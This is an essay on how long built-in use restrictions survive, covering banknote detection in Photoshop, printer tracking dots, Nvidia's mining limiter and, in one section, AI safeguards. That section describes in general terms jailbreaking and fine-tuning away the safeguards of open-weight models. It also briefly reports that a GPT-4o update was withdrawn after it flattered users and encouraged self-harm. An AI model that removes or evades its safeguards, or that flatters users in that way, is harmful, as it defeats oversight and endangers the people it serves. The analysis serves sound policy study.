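# How long built-in use restrictions last: banknote detection, printer tracking dots, region codes, mining limiters and AI safeguards

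## What a built-in restriction is and how its survival can be measured

A built-in restriction is a limit that a maker places inside a tool to stop, slow or trace certain uses by the tool's owner. The tool is usually a general-purpose one, such as an image editor or a graphics card, and the restriction targets only a few of its many uses. Developers of AI models now do something similar when they train chatbots to decline requests for help with weapons. It is unclear how long such limits will last, but restrictions in older technologies have a longer record.

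Four of these restrictions have enough public history to study. Image editors such as Photoshop contain a counterfeit deterrence system (CDS), software from a group of central banks that keeps the program from opening detailed images of banknotes. Many colour laser printers add tracking dots to each page, a faint yellow pattern that identifies the printer. Region codes on film and game discs let them play only on devices sold for the same part of the world. In 2021 the graphics card maker Nvidia introduced Lite Hash Rate (LHR), a limiter that slowed its cards when owners used them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which involved performing enormous numbers of calculations to earn coins.

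These limits do little for the buyer. The maker adds them because someone else wants them or because they help its own business. Adobe put banknote-detection software into Photoshop at the request of the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, a consortium of central banks, according to Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS*. Law enforcement asked for the printer dots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, investigated them, and its *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reports that the US Secret Service admitted to a deal with selected manufacturers, ostensibly to identify counterfeiters. An industry body in California required makers of DVD players to build in region control, according to the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, which was investigating whether film companies used the system to keep out cheaper imports. Nvidia used its mining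 limiter to manage its own customers. Writing for the company in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) presented the limiter as a way to get cards to gamers and announced a separate line of processors for miners.

### Blocking, slowing and tracing

The CDS and region codes block a use, so the picture does not open or the disc does not play. Nvidia's limiter only slowed a use. The graphics card's driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about 50 percent, so an owner could still mine at roughly half the income per card. Tracking dots don't block or slow printing, and the page looks normal, but EFF found that the dots on at least one line of printers record the date, the time and the printer's serial number.

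Failure looks different for each type of restriction. When a blocking restriction fails, the owner sees the banknote on the screen. A slowing restriction works by reducing the owner's profit, so it can lose its effect even if nobody tampers with it. If the price of the coin doubles, a miner limited to half speed earns as much as he would have earned at full speed at the old price. A trace works only through a later investigation or the owner's fear of one, and outsiders can hardly tell whether it is still there. EFF stopped updating its list of printers with and without visible dots, and in 2017 it warned that all recent colour laser models probably carried some tracking code, including those it had listed as free of yellow dots.

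A maker can combine these functions or keep them separate. The CDS, for example, cannot track anyone's use of a computer, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Banknotes & Counterfeit Deterrence*. A trace can also be visible to the user. In *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, Ross Anderson (2020) recalls business programs that displayed the registered customer's name on the screen. An honest customer would hesitate to give a colleague a copy, although a pirate could register under a false name.

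### The owner's copy and the maker's server

All four historical restrictions are built into something the buyer takes home, so the owner has the whole mechanism and can study it for as long as he likes. Anderson, who worked on copy protection in the 1980s, says the usual result was that hobbyists removed the checks from commercial programs for sport and raced each other to publish the unprotected versions. His remedy is to keep some critical part of the program where customers cannot copy it, in separate hardware or, nowadays, on the company's servers.

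A restriction in the owner's copy is also weak because one skilled person can defeat it for everyone. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (2021), miners would need to alter only one driver, which would then let every card of that model mine at full speed.

When a restriction runs on the maker's server, the customer sends requests to the program that enforces it but never holds that program. The maker can look for bypasses (ways to make a tool do what its restriction should prevent), repair the restriction for all customers at once, and act against people who keep trying. *Preventing AI Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how an AI service may respond to a user whose requests are repeatedly blocked by a filter, with a warning, then reduced access, or even a ban. The same monitoring can compromise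 the privacy of users who have done nothing wrong.

### False positives and false negatives

Any restriction that has to recognise a use can wrongly block a lawful use (a false positive) or let through a use that the maker wanted to block (a false negative). Making the detector stricter usually means more false positives and fewer false negatives. Because the unwanted use is rare, makers have a reason to set the detector laxer. Suppose one image in 100,000 is a banknote and the detector wrongly blocks one innocent image in 1,000. Out of 100,000 images, it then blocks about 100 innocent ones to stop a single banknote, and most of those 100 belong to paying customers.

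Adobe seems to have been concerned about false positives too. In *Software Detection of Currency*, Murdoch (2004) tested the banknote software with automatically generated images and could not produce a false positive, which suggested to him that its designers had favoured false negatives. He also reported a statement from Adobe that earlier versions had an unacceptable rate of false positives. Printers with tracking dots avoid this problem because they mark every page, counterfeit or not, but this reduces everyone's privacy.

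### Four dates

"How long did it last?" has at least four answers, each with its own date.

1. **The first public bypass.** Someone shows openly that the restriction can fail. Earlier private bypasses may exist, but nobody can date them.
2. **The first bypass that needs no skill.** Someone turns the trick into a program, a service or a product that any owner can use.
3. **Withdrawal.** The maker switches the restriction off or leaves it out of new products.
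4. **The end of its effect.** From this point on, the restriction no longer reduces the harm it was aimed at.

The dates can be far apart, and some may never come. When a bypass is widely known and neither the maker nor the authorities act on it, the restriction is tolerated, meaning that it remains in the product but owners who care bypass it.

The distinction between a first bypass and an easy one has a precedent in computer security. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) used reports of break-ins from 1996 to 1999 to follow three software flaws from discovery to what they called death. Their model includes a "scripting" stage, when someone automates an attack so that people with little or no skill can carry it out. A flaw in phf, a small directory program that came with popular web servers, was publicly disclosed on 5 February 1996, and the first known script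 appeared in June. Reported intrusions did not rise much until August, and they continued until November 1998 although a fix had been available since early 1996. In *Vulnerability Research*, Arbaugh wrote of the three cases that automation, rather than disclosure, appeared to drive the intrusions.

That is suggestive, but three flaws are a small sample, and the data cover only victims who chose to report. The phf flaw was also easy to exploit by hand, so its script may have added convenience and publicity more than skill. Still, reports continued long after the fix, and some administrators took years to install it or never did, even though they had every reason to want it. An owner who wants a tool's restriction gone has a reason never to install a repair that would restore it.

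Sometimes a bypass requires equipment that few people have. In 1995 the researcher Markus Kuhn reconstructed scrambled pay-TV pictures without the key, but doing it in real time took a university supercomputer. By 2000 a PC was enough. Anderson judges that this kind of scrambling lasted long enough, if only just. On that view, it remained useful after the bypass was public, until a PC could do the work. He also remembers a restriction that held because nobody bothered to break it. In 1981 his employer's stock-control software displayed a fault message every few months, and the customer had to phone for a password. Anyone who understood the scheme could have beaten it easily, but usually a junior clerk saw the message and rang the office.

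The date when a restriction stops having an effect is the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the restriction. Video games offer one of the few good comparisons. Denuvo is a copy-protection program for PC games, and hobbyist groups crack it at unpredictable times. William M. Volckmann II used that randomness to estimate what the protection was worth. TechSpot reported that a crack soon after launch costs a game about 20 percent of its revenue, while protection that holds for at least 12 weeks prevents practically all of the loss. According to heise online's *Games*, a German news report on the same study, 20 percent is the median loss and 15 percent is the average. After the twelfth week, a PC game earns so little that a crack hardly affects its total revenue.

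A game cracked in week thirteen will appear on every list of broken protections, even though its protection did nearly everything the publisher could have wanted. By that week there is almost nothing left to protect, even in a game that nobody ever cracks. The estimate depends on the timing of cracks being close to random, so the comparison is less reliable if cracking groups target the most popular games first.

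A restriction can also be useless from its first day without anyone breaking it. The Beatles' *Sergeant Pepper* contained a 20 kHz tone that in theory would combine with a 21 kHz signal inside tape recorders and leave a 1 kHz whistle on any home copy. Anderson writes that many record players could not reproduce the tone and that the scheme did not work. More often, a restriction is useless because people can use a substitute, another tool that does the same job without the restriction. The banknote check in one image editor may remain unbroken for decades while counterfeiters use a different editor.

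People who argue about whether restrictions "work" often have different dates in mind. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected to a New York proposal that would make 3D printers block gun parts, calling it "the same problem as DRM" (digital rights management, the technical protection of copyrighted works). His comparison has a good deal of historical support as a forecast that skilled people will find a bypass. But a quick first bypass would not show whether the block reduces the number of guns printed by people without skill.

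### The same distinctions in AI models

An AI language model consists largely of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and change such a model. An API model stays on the provider's servers, and users can reach it only by sending requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data.

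Developers build safeguards into both sorts of model. One is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. It is a form of fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, so the safeguard is in the model's weights. Another is a classifier, a separate program that judges whether to block a request or an answer. Users can attack either safeguard by jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model produces what its safeguards should prevent.

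Someone who holds the weights has stronger means, since they can switch off a classifier that came with the download and fine-tune the refusals away. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work laborious. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort needed to remove the safeguards. As with Nvidia's driver, users don't each have to repeat the work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that one altered copy can spread to many people, while a developer's later fix reaches only those who choose to adopt it. They add that fine-tuning and running the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, which keeps some of the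 barrier in place.

Companies that offer a model through an API can withdraw a version after release. OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month according to Casper and colleagues.

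A provider also has to accept some false positives. An earlier classifier system at Anthropic, which develops Claude, made the model somewhat more likely to refuse harmless questions, which frustrated users. For the system's successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on production traffic, or 500 refusals per million requests. Some of those requests presumably deserved a refusal, so 500 per million is an upper limit on false positives.

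A provider's ability to repair a safeguard on its server also complicates the dates. A bypass may work for a week and then stop, and another may follow a month later, so the safeguard's record is a series of gaps of different lengths. In a downloaded model, a gap stays open for as long as someone keeps the copy. The questions to answer are why the four dates fell where they did for banknote detection, tracking dots, region codes and Nvidia's limiter, and whether the same causes apply to AI safeguards, either in the owner's copy or on the provider's server.

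## Banknote detection in copiers, scanners and image editors

Two separate systems keep office and home equipment from copying money, and people often confuse them. Colour photocopiers check for a pattern of small rings on the banknote. Image editors and some scanners and home printers contain the central banks' counterfeit deterrence system (CDS), which detects a different feature of the design. Some US notes carry features for both systems. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), a study for the agency that prints the dollar, lists a set of patterns and colours to deter photocopying and another feature, hidden in the note's fine lines, to deter digital reproduction.

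Central banks needed banknote detection because an older defence had stopped working. *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) describes how designers used to draw notes so that low-resolution copies would show false patterns. Modern equipment copies at too high a resolution for this to work. Cheap home and office machines became able to produce passable notes, and the number of small counterfeiting operations grew.

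### The ring pattern in colour copiers

In February 2002, Markus Kuhn worked out how colour copiers detect banknotes. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002) explains that the machines check for five circles, each one millimetre wide, in a fixed arrangement. The circles are usually yellow, though some notes have them in green or orange, and designers hide them in the artwork. They looked like musical notation on the £20 note of the time, stars on the euro notes, and the zeros of many small yellow 20s on the new $20 note.

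Clayton (2004), in *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, reported that five circles on an otherwise blank sheet made one copier signal that it had found currency. He also mentioned hearsay that the Japanese company Omron invented the pattern. Such a simple mark suits copiers, which have to check each page quickly. Anyone can also stop that copier from duplicating a concert ticket by printing the circles on it.

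### From opening a file to the refusal message

The second system began as a project to deter people from counterfeiting with personal computers. According to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, the central bank governors of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, authorised its development in May 2000. Digimarc, an Oregon company that specialises in digital watermarks, wrote the software. Digital watermarks are patterns that a program can recognise but a person normally overlooks. The central banks then offered the software free to companies that make imaging products.

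Adobe included the system in Photoshop CS, released in October 2003, without telling its customers. The press found out in January 2004. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* reported at the time that the central banks had asked Adobe not to publicise the feature. An Adobe spokesman said the company was not the first to adopt it. A spokeswoman for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cited confidentiality agreements and would not say how many companies had done so. Outsiders therefore don't know when the system first went on sale. Murdoch and Laurie's December 2004 talk, *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security*, listed Photoshop, its rival Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software among the products that contained it.

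When someone opens a picture, Photoshop first runs Digimarc's code on it. Adobe received this code as a finished component. Both Adobe and Jasc, the maker of Paint Shop Pro, said they had no access to the source code or the details of how it worked.

The code then examines the image for signs of a protected banknote. Murdoch and Laurie found that a fragment of a note could be enough. Murdoch inferred the next step from how long the editors took. Ordinary pictures opened quickly, and an unaltered banknote soon produced an error message. Borderline pictures took a few seconds longer, whether the editor accepted or rejected them.

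He suggested that the code runs a series of tests, starting with the fastest and roughest, and keeps a running score of how much the picture resembles a banknote. If the score passes an upper limit, the program doesn't open the picture. If it falls below a lower limit, the picture opens. Anything in between goes on to a slower and presumably more accurate test. A holiday photograph would need only the first test, so hardly any customer would have to wait, which fits the central banks' assurance that people would notice no difference in performance. His explanation remains a guess, because the central banks kept the method secret.

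If the code identifies a banknote, the editor does not open the file and shows a message instead. The message refers the user to rulesforuse.org, the central banks' website, which lists each country's rules on reproducing money and sometimes provides images that people may legally use. Printers block the note at a later stage. Some printers produced only an inch or so of the note, followed by the web address, according to a report in the British newspaper *The Observer* that the journalist Declan McCullagh reposted to his mailing list (McCullagh (2004), *Eurocrats order software to include do-not-copy-currency feature*).

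### Murdoch's tests

Every copy of Photoshop CS contained the detector, so Murdoch could test it without anyone's permission. He concluded that the rings copiers detect probably played no part in triggering the block. An image of a £10 note that contained every ring pattern he knew of still opened, so the rings were not sufficient. They were not necessary either, because another image was blocked even after he had blanked out the rings, as was an image of a new $20 note with no rings in it.

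Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro also gave the same results on borderline images, which would be unlikely if each company had written its own detector. Murdoch found the letters DMRC, Digimarc's stock symbol, in the code, and news reports later confirmed that Digimarc wrote it. Because the companies share one component, the central banks can improve it once for all of them, but an image that gets past the detector in one editor will probably get past it in the other.

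Murdoch's failure to produce a false positive is good evidence that wrongful blocks were rare, but not of how rare. Photoshop's customers open so many pictures that an error rate too low for one researcher to notice could still affect some customers. Adobe had rejected earlier versions that produced too many false positives, which it could do because nobody required it to accept the software.

Because of this caution, the detector missed some banknotes. By 2004 Murdoch had seen reports that people could easily get images of notes past it, and he thought a skilled person could probably disable the check inside the editor. The first public bypass therefore came no later than 2004, little more than a year after Photoshop CS came out. Murdoch tested only a few British and American notes on that year's software, so today's version may behave differently.

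### Secret code and open-source editors

The detection software cost nothing, but some image editors could not use it. Open-source programs let anyone read and change their source code. Many, including the image editor GIMP, use the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes the program to make its source code available. Murdoch and Laurie pointed out that a secret component could not go into such a program.

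Publishing the detector would remove the licensing problem, but a counterfeiter could then delete it from the program. McCullagh imagined that GIMP's developers would add the check as an option users could turn off when building the program from source. He also doubted that a European law would influence them, since some students in Berkeley seemed to be coordinating the work.

Murdoch and Laurie conceded that easy removal might not matter if the goal was only to stop casual counterfeiters. Most people who want to print a single $20 note will not rebuild an image editor first. But one programmer could rebuild it for all of them, as with Nvidia's driver. Free editors that never had the check were also available to download from the beginning as substitutes for Photoshop.

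### The proposal for a European law

The European Central Bank (ECB) wanted to make the software compulsory. At its request, the European Union's anti-fraud office, OLAF, considered a law that would have required detection technology in products made, imported or sold in the EU. The proposed wording, which Murdoch and Laurie quote, covered anything "capable of capturing images or transferring images into, or out of, computer systems", as well as anything capable of manipulating or producing digital images "for the purposes of counterfeiting".

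Murdoch and Laurie asked which products the proposal would cover. Besides GIMP, they suggested the programming language Perl, the core of the Linux operating system, and GCC, a tool that turns source code into working programs. None of these has much to do with banknotes, but all of them can handle image data or help to build programs that do. The scope was even harder to judge because the proposal's last few words, "for the purposes of counterfeiting", could apply to everything it listed or only to the final item. The law would have covered hardly any legitimate products on the first reading and nearly every computer on the second. They also asked how the law would deal with people who were allowed to copy currency.

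The consultation closed on 19 December 2003, a few weeks before the public learned that Photoshop already contained such software. Newspapers reported that the aim was to have a law by December 2004. By May 2004, however, OLAF had put the plan "on ice", according to European Voice (2004), a newspaper on EU affairs. Elisabeth Werner, a spokeswoman for the European Commission, said that officials preferred to see first whether voluntary agreements were enough. The central banks already had agreements with Adobe and Jasc and were trying to bring in more companies. An ECB expert told the newspaper that legislation remained possible if the talks failed.

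Ten days later, *The Observer* said that manufacturers would be forced to comply and that the EU would draft the law by the end of the year. The article also said that the imaging software looked for the five rings. Clayton corrected the claim about the rings on a cryptography mailing list within the week. Later in 2004, according to The Irish Times' *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery*, the ECB was still asking for EU-wide rules that would bind manufacturers and importers.

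No law requiring banknote detection seems to have been passed. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group describes adoption as voluntary. The European Central Bank (2025) wrote in an opinion on an EU programme against counterfeiting that the group supports and uses deterrence systems, but did not mention any duty to install them.

Companies made these voluntary agreements while a law was still possible, so they may have felt some pressure. Still, customers benefited from the lack of a law, because Adobe was able to reject a detector that blocked too many innocent pictures. A company legally required to include the detector would have had a weaker position and might have had to ship the early versions as they were. Without a law, the free editors also did not have to include a detector.

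### The system today

Photoshop still contains the CDS more than twenty years later. Adobe now explains it openly in a short notice, and lawful users still run into it. In December 2025, a customer complained on Adobe's forum about the current version, Photoshop 2026 (Ripps, 2025, *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it*). He had photographed a receipt together with some cash and wanted to edit the picture. Photoshop displayed a message that it did not support "the printing of note images", although he had only tried to open the file.

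Ripps quoted the American rules in his defence. They permit a colour illustration of US currency if it is one-sided, it is less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the size of the real note, and its maker destroys the files after their final use. An Adobe employee replied that the central banks had asked for the feature. Ripps answered that this did not explain what was illegal about opening a photograph. Another forum member wrote that Photoshop had blocked pictures of currency for as long as he could remember.

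The picture did contain banknotes, but if Ripps read the rules correctly, the detector blocked a lawful use, which to a customer is a false positive. Software that recognises a banknote in a file can't detect whether the user will print the picture, or at what size. Murdoch's tests were unlikely to reveal this kind of error because he was investigating which images count as currency, and legality also depends on what people do with them. One forum thread with a few hundred views is too little evidence to judge how common the problem is.

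The central banks have a contract that pays Digimarc to develop, deploy, support and improve the system. Digimarc's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a relationship of nearly 30 years, so the work began before the G10 governors formally authorised the project. In December 2022, two years ahead of schedule, the central banks extended the contract by five years, and it now runs until 31 December 2029.

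The central banks' contract supplied 41 percent of Digimarc's revenue in 2025. Total revenue was $33.9 million, according to Digimarc (2026), so the banks paid about $13.9 million that year. Their budget for the work was $1.8 million smaller than in 2024, but the sum is still large for a feature that most Photoshop users never notice. Adobe gets the code free, and the organisations that want the restriction pay for it. Digimarc is less secure than the contract because it lost $32.3 million in 2025, nearly as much as its revenue. Its free cash flow did turn positive in the final quarter.

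People could bypass the CDS by 2004, and could avoid it without any skill by using a different editor. There is still no sign that it has been withdrawn.

### Has it reduced counterfeiting?

The answer depends partly on who makes counterfeits. The National Research Council sorted American counterfeiters into five classes. Primitive counterfeiters alter genuine notes by hand, for example by pasting new numbers onto a $10 bill so it passes for $100. Opportunists are typically young adults, with a median age of perhaps 18, who print a few notes at a time on equipment they own for other reasons. Petty criminals use similar equipment but add better paper and inks, and intend to keep counterfeiting. Professional criminals print large quantities, often on offset presses. State-sponsored counterfeiters use the same processes as the government.

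The Secret Service supplied figures for the 2005 fiscal year on the face value of counterfeits that people in the United States had accepted as real money, at least at first.

| Class | Main method | Passed in the US, fiscal 2005 | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Primitive | Handwork on genuine notes | Negligible | – |
| Opportunist and petty criminal | Ink-jet printers, colour copiers and laser printers | $31.3 million | 56% |
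| Professional criminal | Offset presses | $23.5 million | 42% |
| State-sponsored | Engraved plates | $1.4 million | 2% |

Software like the CDS matters mainly for opportunists and petty criminals. A teenager who scans a $20 note on impulse may give up when Photoshop will not open the image. The National Research Council considered such casual counterfeiters the most significant threat to the dollar, because they are scattered and need little skill. It also wrote that the blocks in printers, scanners and software "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting", though a determined hacker could get around them. That judgement is reasonable, but the Council offered no measurements to support it. Petty criminals are more persistent and exchange advice online, so once one of them has prepared a good image, the others can use the same file.

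The growth of digital counterfeiting is weak evidence against the CDS, because it might have grown even faster without the system. In 1995 less than 1 percent of the counterfeit notes detected in the United States were digital copies, according to the National Research Council, and by 2005 the share was 54 percent. Most of this period came before Photoshop CS, and the CDS was still new at the end of it, when many people would have kept their older software. Only the newest $10, $20 and $50 notes had the feature for digital detection, and all-in-one scanner-printers often had no detection at all.

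Meanwhile, the total value of counterfeits passed inside the country had stayed at about $40 million to $50 million a year. Home printing seems to have largely replaced older methods. If so, blocking it could also send some counterfeiters back to other methods, and would reduce the total less than it reduced digital copies.

Comparing types of machine gives more encouraging evidence, at least for the older ring system. Ink-jet printers accounted for $29.2 million of the counterfeits passed in 2005, compared with $2.2 million for colour copiers and laser printers. The copiers had ring detection, and many of the laser printers also added tracking dots. These restrictions may have driven counterfeiters to ink-jets, but ink-jets were also cheap, produced excellent images and were in far more homes, so they might have dominated anyway.

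Even a very effective block on production may keep less counterfeit money out of circulation than a note that shop staff can check. The committee used a simple model of how counterfeits move from the printer into circulation to compare two hypothetical security features. The first prevents 90 percent of attempts to make a counterfeit note but only 10 percent of attempts to spend one, and for the second the percentages are reversed. In the model, the second feature leaves only a third as much counterfeit money in circulation as the first.

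This is because a block on production has one chance to work, whereas every cashier who receives the note has another chance to reject it. The committee made up these percentages for illustration and warned against using the model for policy until someone had tested it. Still, a detector in an image editor acts on production, so it would have to stop a great many counterfeits to match a watermark that people look at.

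The European Central Bank counted 230,534 counterfeit euro notes in the first half of 2003, before the software became public. The Irish Times reported about 307,000 for the first half of 2004 and described this as a slight fall from 311,000 a year earlier, which does not match the ECB's own count for 2003. There were 300,000 counterfeits in the first half of 2006 and 265,000 in the second, and Central Banking's *ECB says 265,000 counterfeit euro notes detected* reported little variation over the previous three years. The introduction of the CDS is not visible in these figures.

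Counterfeiting is much less of a problem today. Agence Europe's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes detected remains very low* reports that the authorities withdrew 467,000 counterfeits in 2023, or 16 for every million genuine notes. The rate was even lower in the two preceding years, at 12 and 13 per million. The numbers fell again in 2025, to what the ECB called "one of the lowest levels", according to Central Banking's *Counterfeit notes continued to decline in Europe in 2025*.

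In 2006, 10.6 billion genuine notes were in circulation, so that year's total equals about 53 counterfeits per million genuine notes. The rate therefore fell by roughly 70 percent between 2006 and 2023, while the number of counterfeits fell by only 17 percent. Most of the fall in the rate came from the number of genuine notes, which nearly tripled to about 29 billion. If people keep many of those extra notes at home as savings, the rate will fall even though shops see almost as many counterfeits as before.

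The US dollar already had a very low counterfeiting rate. The National Research Council put it at 5 counterfeits per million notes, compared with 65 for the euro, 160 for the British pound and 1,000 for the Canadian dollar. Photoshop was on sale in all of these places, so the software can hardly explain why the Canadian rate was 200 times the American one. The American rate was low partly because many of the notes in circulation were $1 notes, which few people bother to counterfeit. For $100 notes, the rate was 30 per million.

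All these counts also exclude counterfeits that nobody reports. Someone who hands in a false note gets no compensation and may have to answer questions from the police, so many people don't report it. The Secret Service estimated that the amount of counterfeit currency in circulation was up to five times what it recovered each year. CashEssentials' *US Counterfeit Cash Crackdown* describes a Federal Reserve paper by Ruth Judson that tries to estimate how many counterfeit dollars are in circulation.

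Better counts of counterfeits would not settle whether banknote detection reduced counterfeiting, because central banks changed so much else at the same time. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007) reports that the value of counterfeits passed and seized fell from about $13 million in 2004 to just over $4 million in 2006. The police thought that much of this decline might be due to new banknotes, special enforcement teams and better public awareness. They also mentioned a boom in credit and debit card fraud, which suggests that some criminals had found an easier way to steal. They did not list imaging software as a possible cause. In the euro area, the ECB began to introduce a second series of notes with better security features in 2013, and it also trains people who handle cash.

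Comparing US notes with and without the feature for digital detection would not isolate the feature's effect, because the redesign that added it also gave the notes new background colours. Volckmann could estimate the value of Denuvo because games lost their protection at different times, but the CDS offers no such variation. Adobe put it into Photoshop CS for all customers at once, and confidentiality agreements hid which other products had it and since when.

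## Tracking dots in colour laser printers

Police can use tracking dots to trace a fake banknote to the machine that printed it, but the dots do not stop anyone from printing one. Printers have added them for about forty years, and the public has known about them for roughly half that time.

### What the pattern contains

The printer adds the dots to every colour page. Each dot measures about 0.006 inches (0.15 millimetres), according to *Automatic Counterfeit Protection System Code Classification* by van Beusekom, Schreyer and Breuel. The yellow dots have so little contrast with white paper that people rarely notice them, but they look black under blue light.

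The best-known pattern comes from Xerox's DocuColor series, machines common in print shops. Robert Lee, Seth Schoen and three other researchers decoded it in 2005, partly from sample pages sent in by EFF supporters. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, where each position either has a dot or is empty. The top row and leftmost column are only for error checking. Each of the other 14 columns encodes a number in its remaining seven positions.

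The seven positions in a column are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the column's value is the sum of the positions that contain dots. Dots at 16 and 8 make 24, which in the year column means 2024. Other columns give the rest of the date and the time. The serial number fills three or four columns with two digits in each, so printer 00654321 would appear as 00, 65, 43 and 21. About four of the 14 columns were usually empty.

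The printer fills the checking row and column so that every column, and every row below the top one, has an odd number of dots. If a speck of toner looks like an extra dot, one row and one column will have an even number, and the false dot is where they cross.

The printer also repeats the whole grid across the page. Investigators need only one complete copy, which helps when text and pictures cover some of the dots or when they have only a torn piece of paper. Some other printers add the pattern only around the printed areas, and van Beusekom and colleagues found this much harder to read.

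Other manufacturers use different patterns. Canon, for example, arranges its dots in a spiral, according to *Tracing Paper*, a history of the dots by Anzuoni, a small publisher who found them in his own books. Even when nobody outside the industry can decode a pattern, an examiner can measure the distance between its repetitions, which differs from one group of printers to another. This narrows the search to a class of printers but doesn't reveal the serial number. A program written by Van Beusekom and colleagues measured the vertical distance correctly on 61 of 67 test pages.

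### From a page to the printer's owner

A printer's serial number has to be matched to its owner. Van Beusekom and colleagues describe how a licensed laboratory extracts a code from the page and sends it to the manufacturer, which looks up the owner in its database. Although the customer's printer makes the dots, the manufacturer keeps the record needed to trace them, so someone who takes the printer apart can't read or change that record.

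*Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based on government documents, describes a program called BITMAP that police used in the 1990s to trace counterfeits. An investigator scanned a counterfeit with an ordinary PC, and the program identified the make of the machine that had produced it. The program came with a list of contacts, one at each manufacturer, who could identify the specific copier at no charge. By 1998, 23 countries were receiving the program, still on floppy disks.

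An earlier investigation shows what the police could learn without such a code. In 1971, activists raided an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies of the files to newspapers. Anzuoni writes that Xerox helped the FBI establish that the copies came from a Xerox 660 and gave it a list of customers who leased that model. The company then decided not to cooperate further. The FBI had more than 200 agents on the case, but no one was ever prosecuted for the raid.

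### Two decades of near secrecy

Fuji-Xerox, a Japanese-American joint venture, developed the first version of the dots in the mid-1980s. Colour copiers had become good enough at producing counterfeit money to worry governments and banks, and manufacturers feared that governments might restrict or even ban the machines.

In January 1993, central bankers and banknote printers from the G10 countries set up a committee, Special Study Group 2, to deal with the threat. The trade association of Japanese office-machine makers, which represented almost the entire industry, offered a "voluntary arrangement". According to *Tracking dots in printers*, each company would mark the pages its machines printed and send the association a list of its codes every year. The system seems to have started in 1993. Some companies were reluctant, and by 1997 the committee was collecting information about which ones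 were slow to help.

None of them told their customers. In 2001 the forensic examiner Janis Tweedy published an article on the codes in the journal of the American Society of Questioned Document Examiners. Specialists could read it, but few printer owners would have come across it.

The wider public found out about the dots in 2004, when Wilbert de Vries, a Dutch journalist, reported that the railway police were using them to pursue a gang that forged train tickets. Soon afterwards, Peter Crean, a senior research fellow at Xerox, described the system to the magazine PC World. Snopes, a fact-checking site, quotes him as saying that the company's machines put their serial number "in little yellow dots" on every printout.

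EFF published its decoding guide the following year. Schoen told Tom's Hardware (*Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*) that Dell printers costing as little as $299 also printed the dots. EFF then used freedom-of-information law to ask ten federal agencies for their records, and the first documents arrived in December 2008.

In 2008, a US Secret Service agent told USA Today that her agency was the only American body able to read the information. By then, anyone with a magnifying glass and EFF's free program could read a DocuColor page, although most other patterns were still unreadable as far as outsiders knew.

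EFF also listed which printers produced visible dots. All the Samsung and Oki models on the list showed no dots, while nearly all the Canon and Epson models had them. A "no" in the list meant only that the testers had seen no yellow dots. They suspected, for example, that Hewlett-Packard's Color LaserJet 8500 might use some other mark, because most of its sister models had dots. In 2015, EFF offered to publish a statement from any manufacturer that wanted to deny marking its printouts, but EFF's page carries no such denial.

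A page with no extra yellow dots may still carry a tracking mark. Some of the government documents described a later generation of marks. EFF wrote in 2017 that these apparently work by slightly moving dots that the printer would have printed anyway.

### The Dresden study

In 2018, researchers at the Technical University of Dresden published the largest public study of the dots, covering 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers (TU Dresden, *Yellow dots identify printers*, 2018). They wrote an algorithm that finds the dots in a scan, recognises the type of pattern and decodes what it can.

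Reports differ on how much of this was new. The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018) credited the team with discovering four patterns, of 48, 64, 69 and 98 bits (yes-or-no positions). *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018) claims only one new pattern. The paper's count is easier to believe, because the DocuColor grid has 14 columns of seven positions, or 98 bits, so the 98-bit pattern is almost certainly the one that EFF had decoded thirteen years earlier.

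The researchers found no codes on the Brother, Samsung and Tektronix printers in their sample. But EFF's list includes two Brother models with dots, one of which EFF tested itself. Finding no codes on a few printers is therefore weak evidence that the whole brand doesn't use them.

Richter and colleagues proposed that forensic examiners use the dots more, but also released a free tool that masks them. The tool is the first bypass that clearly needed little skill, and it came out more than thirty years after the dots first appeared. EFF's 2005 work doesn't count as a bypass because it read the dots without removing them.

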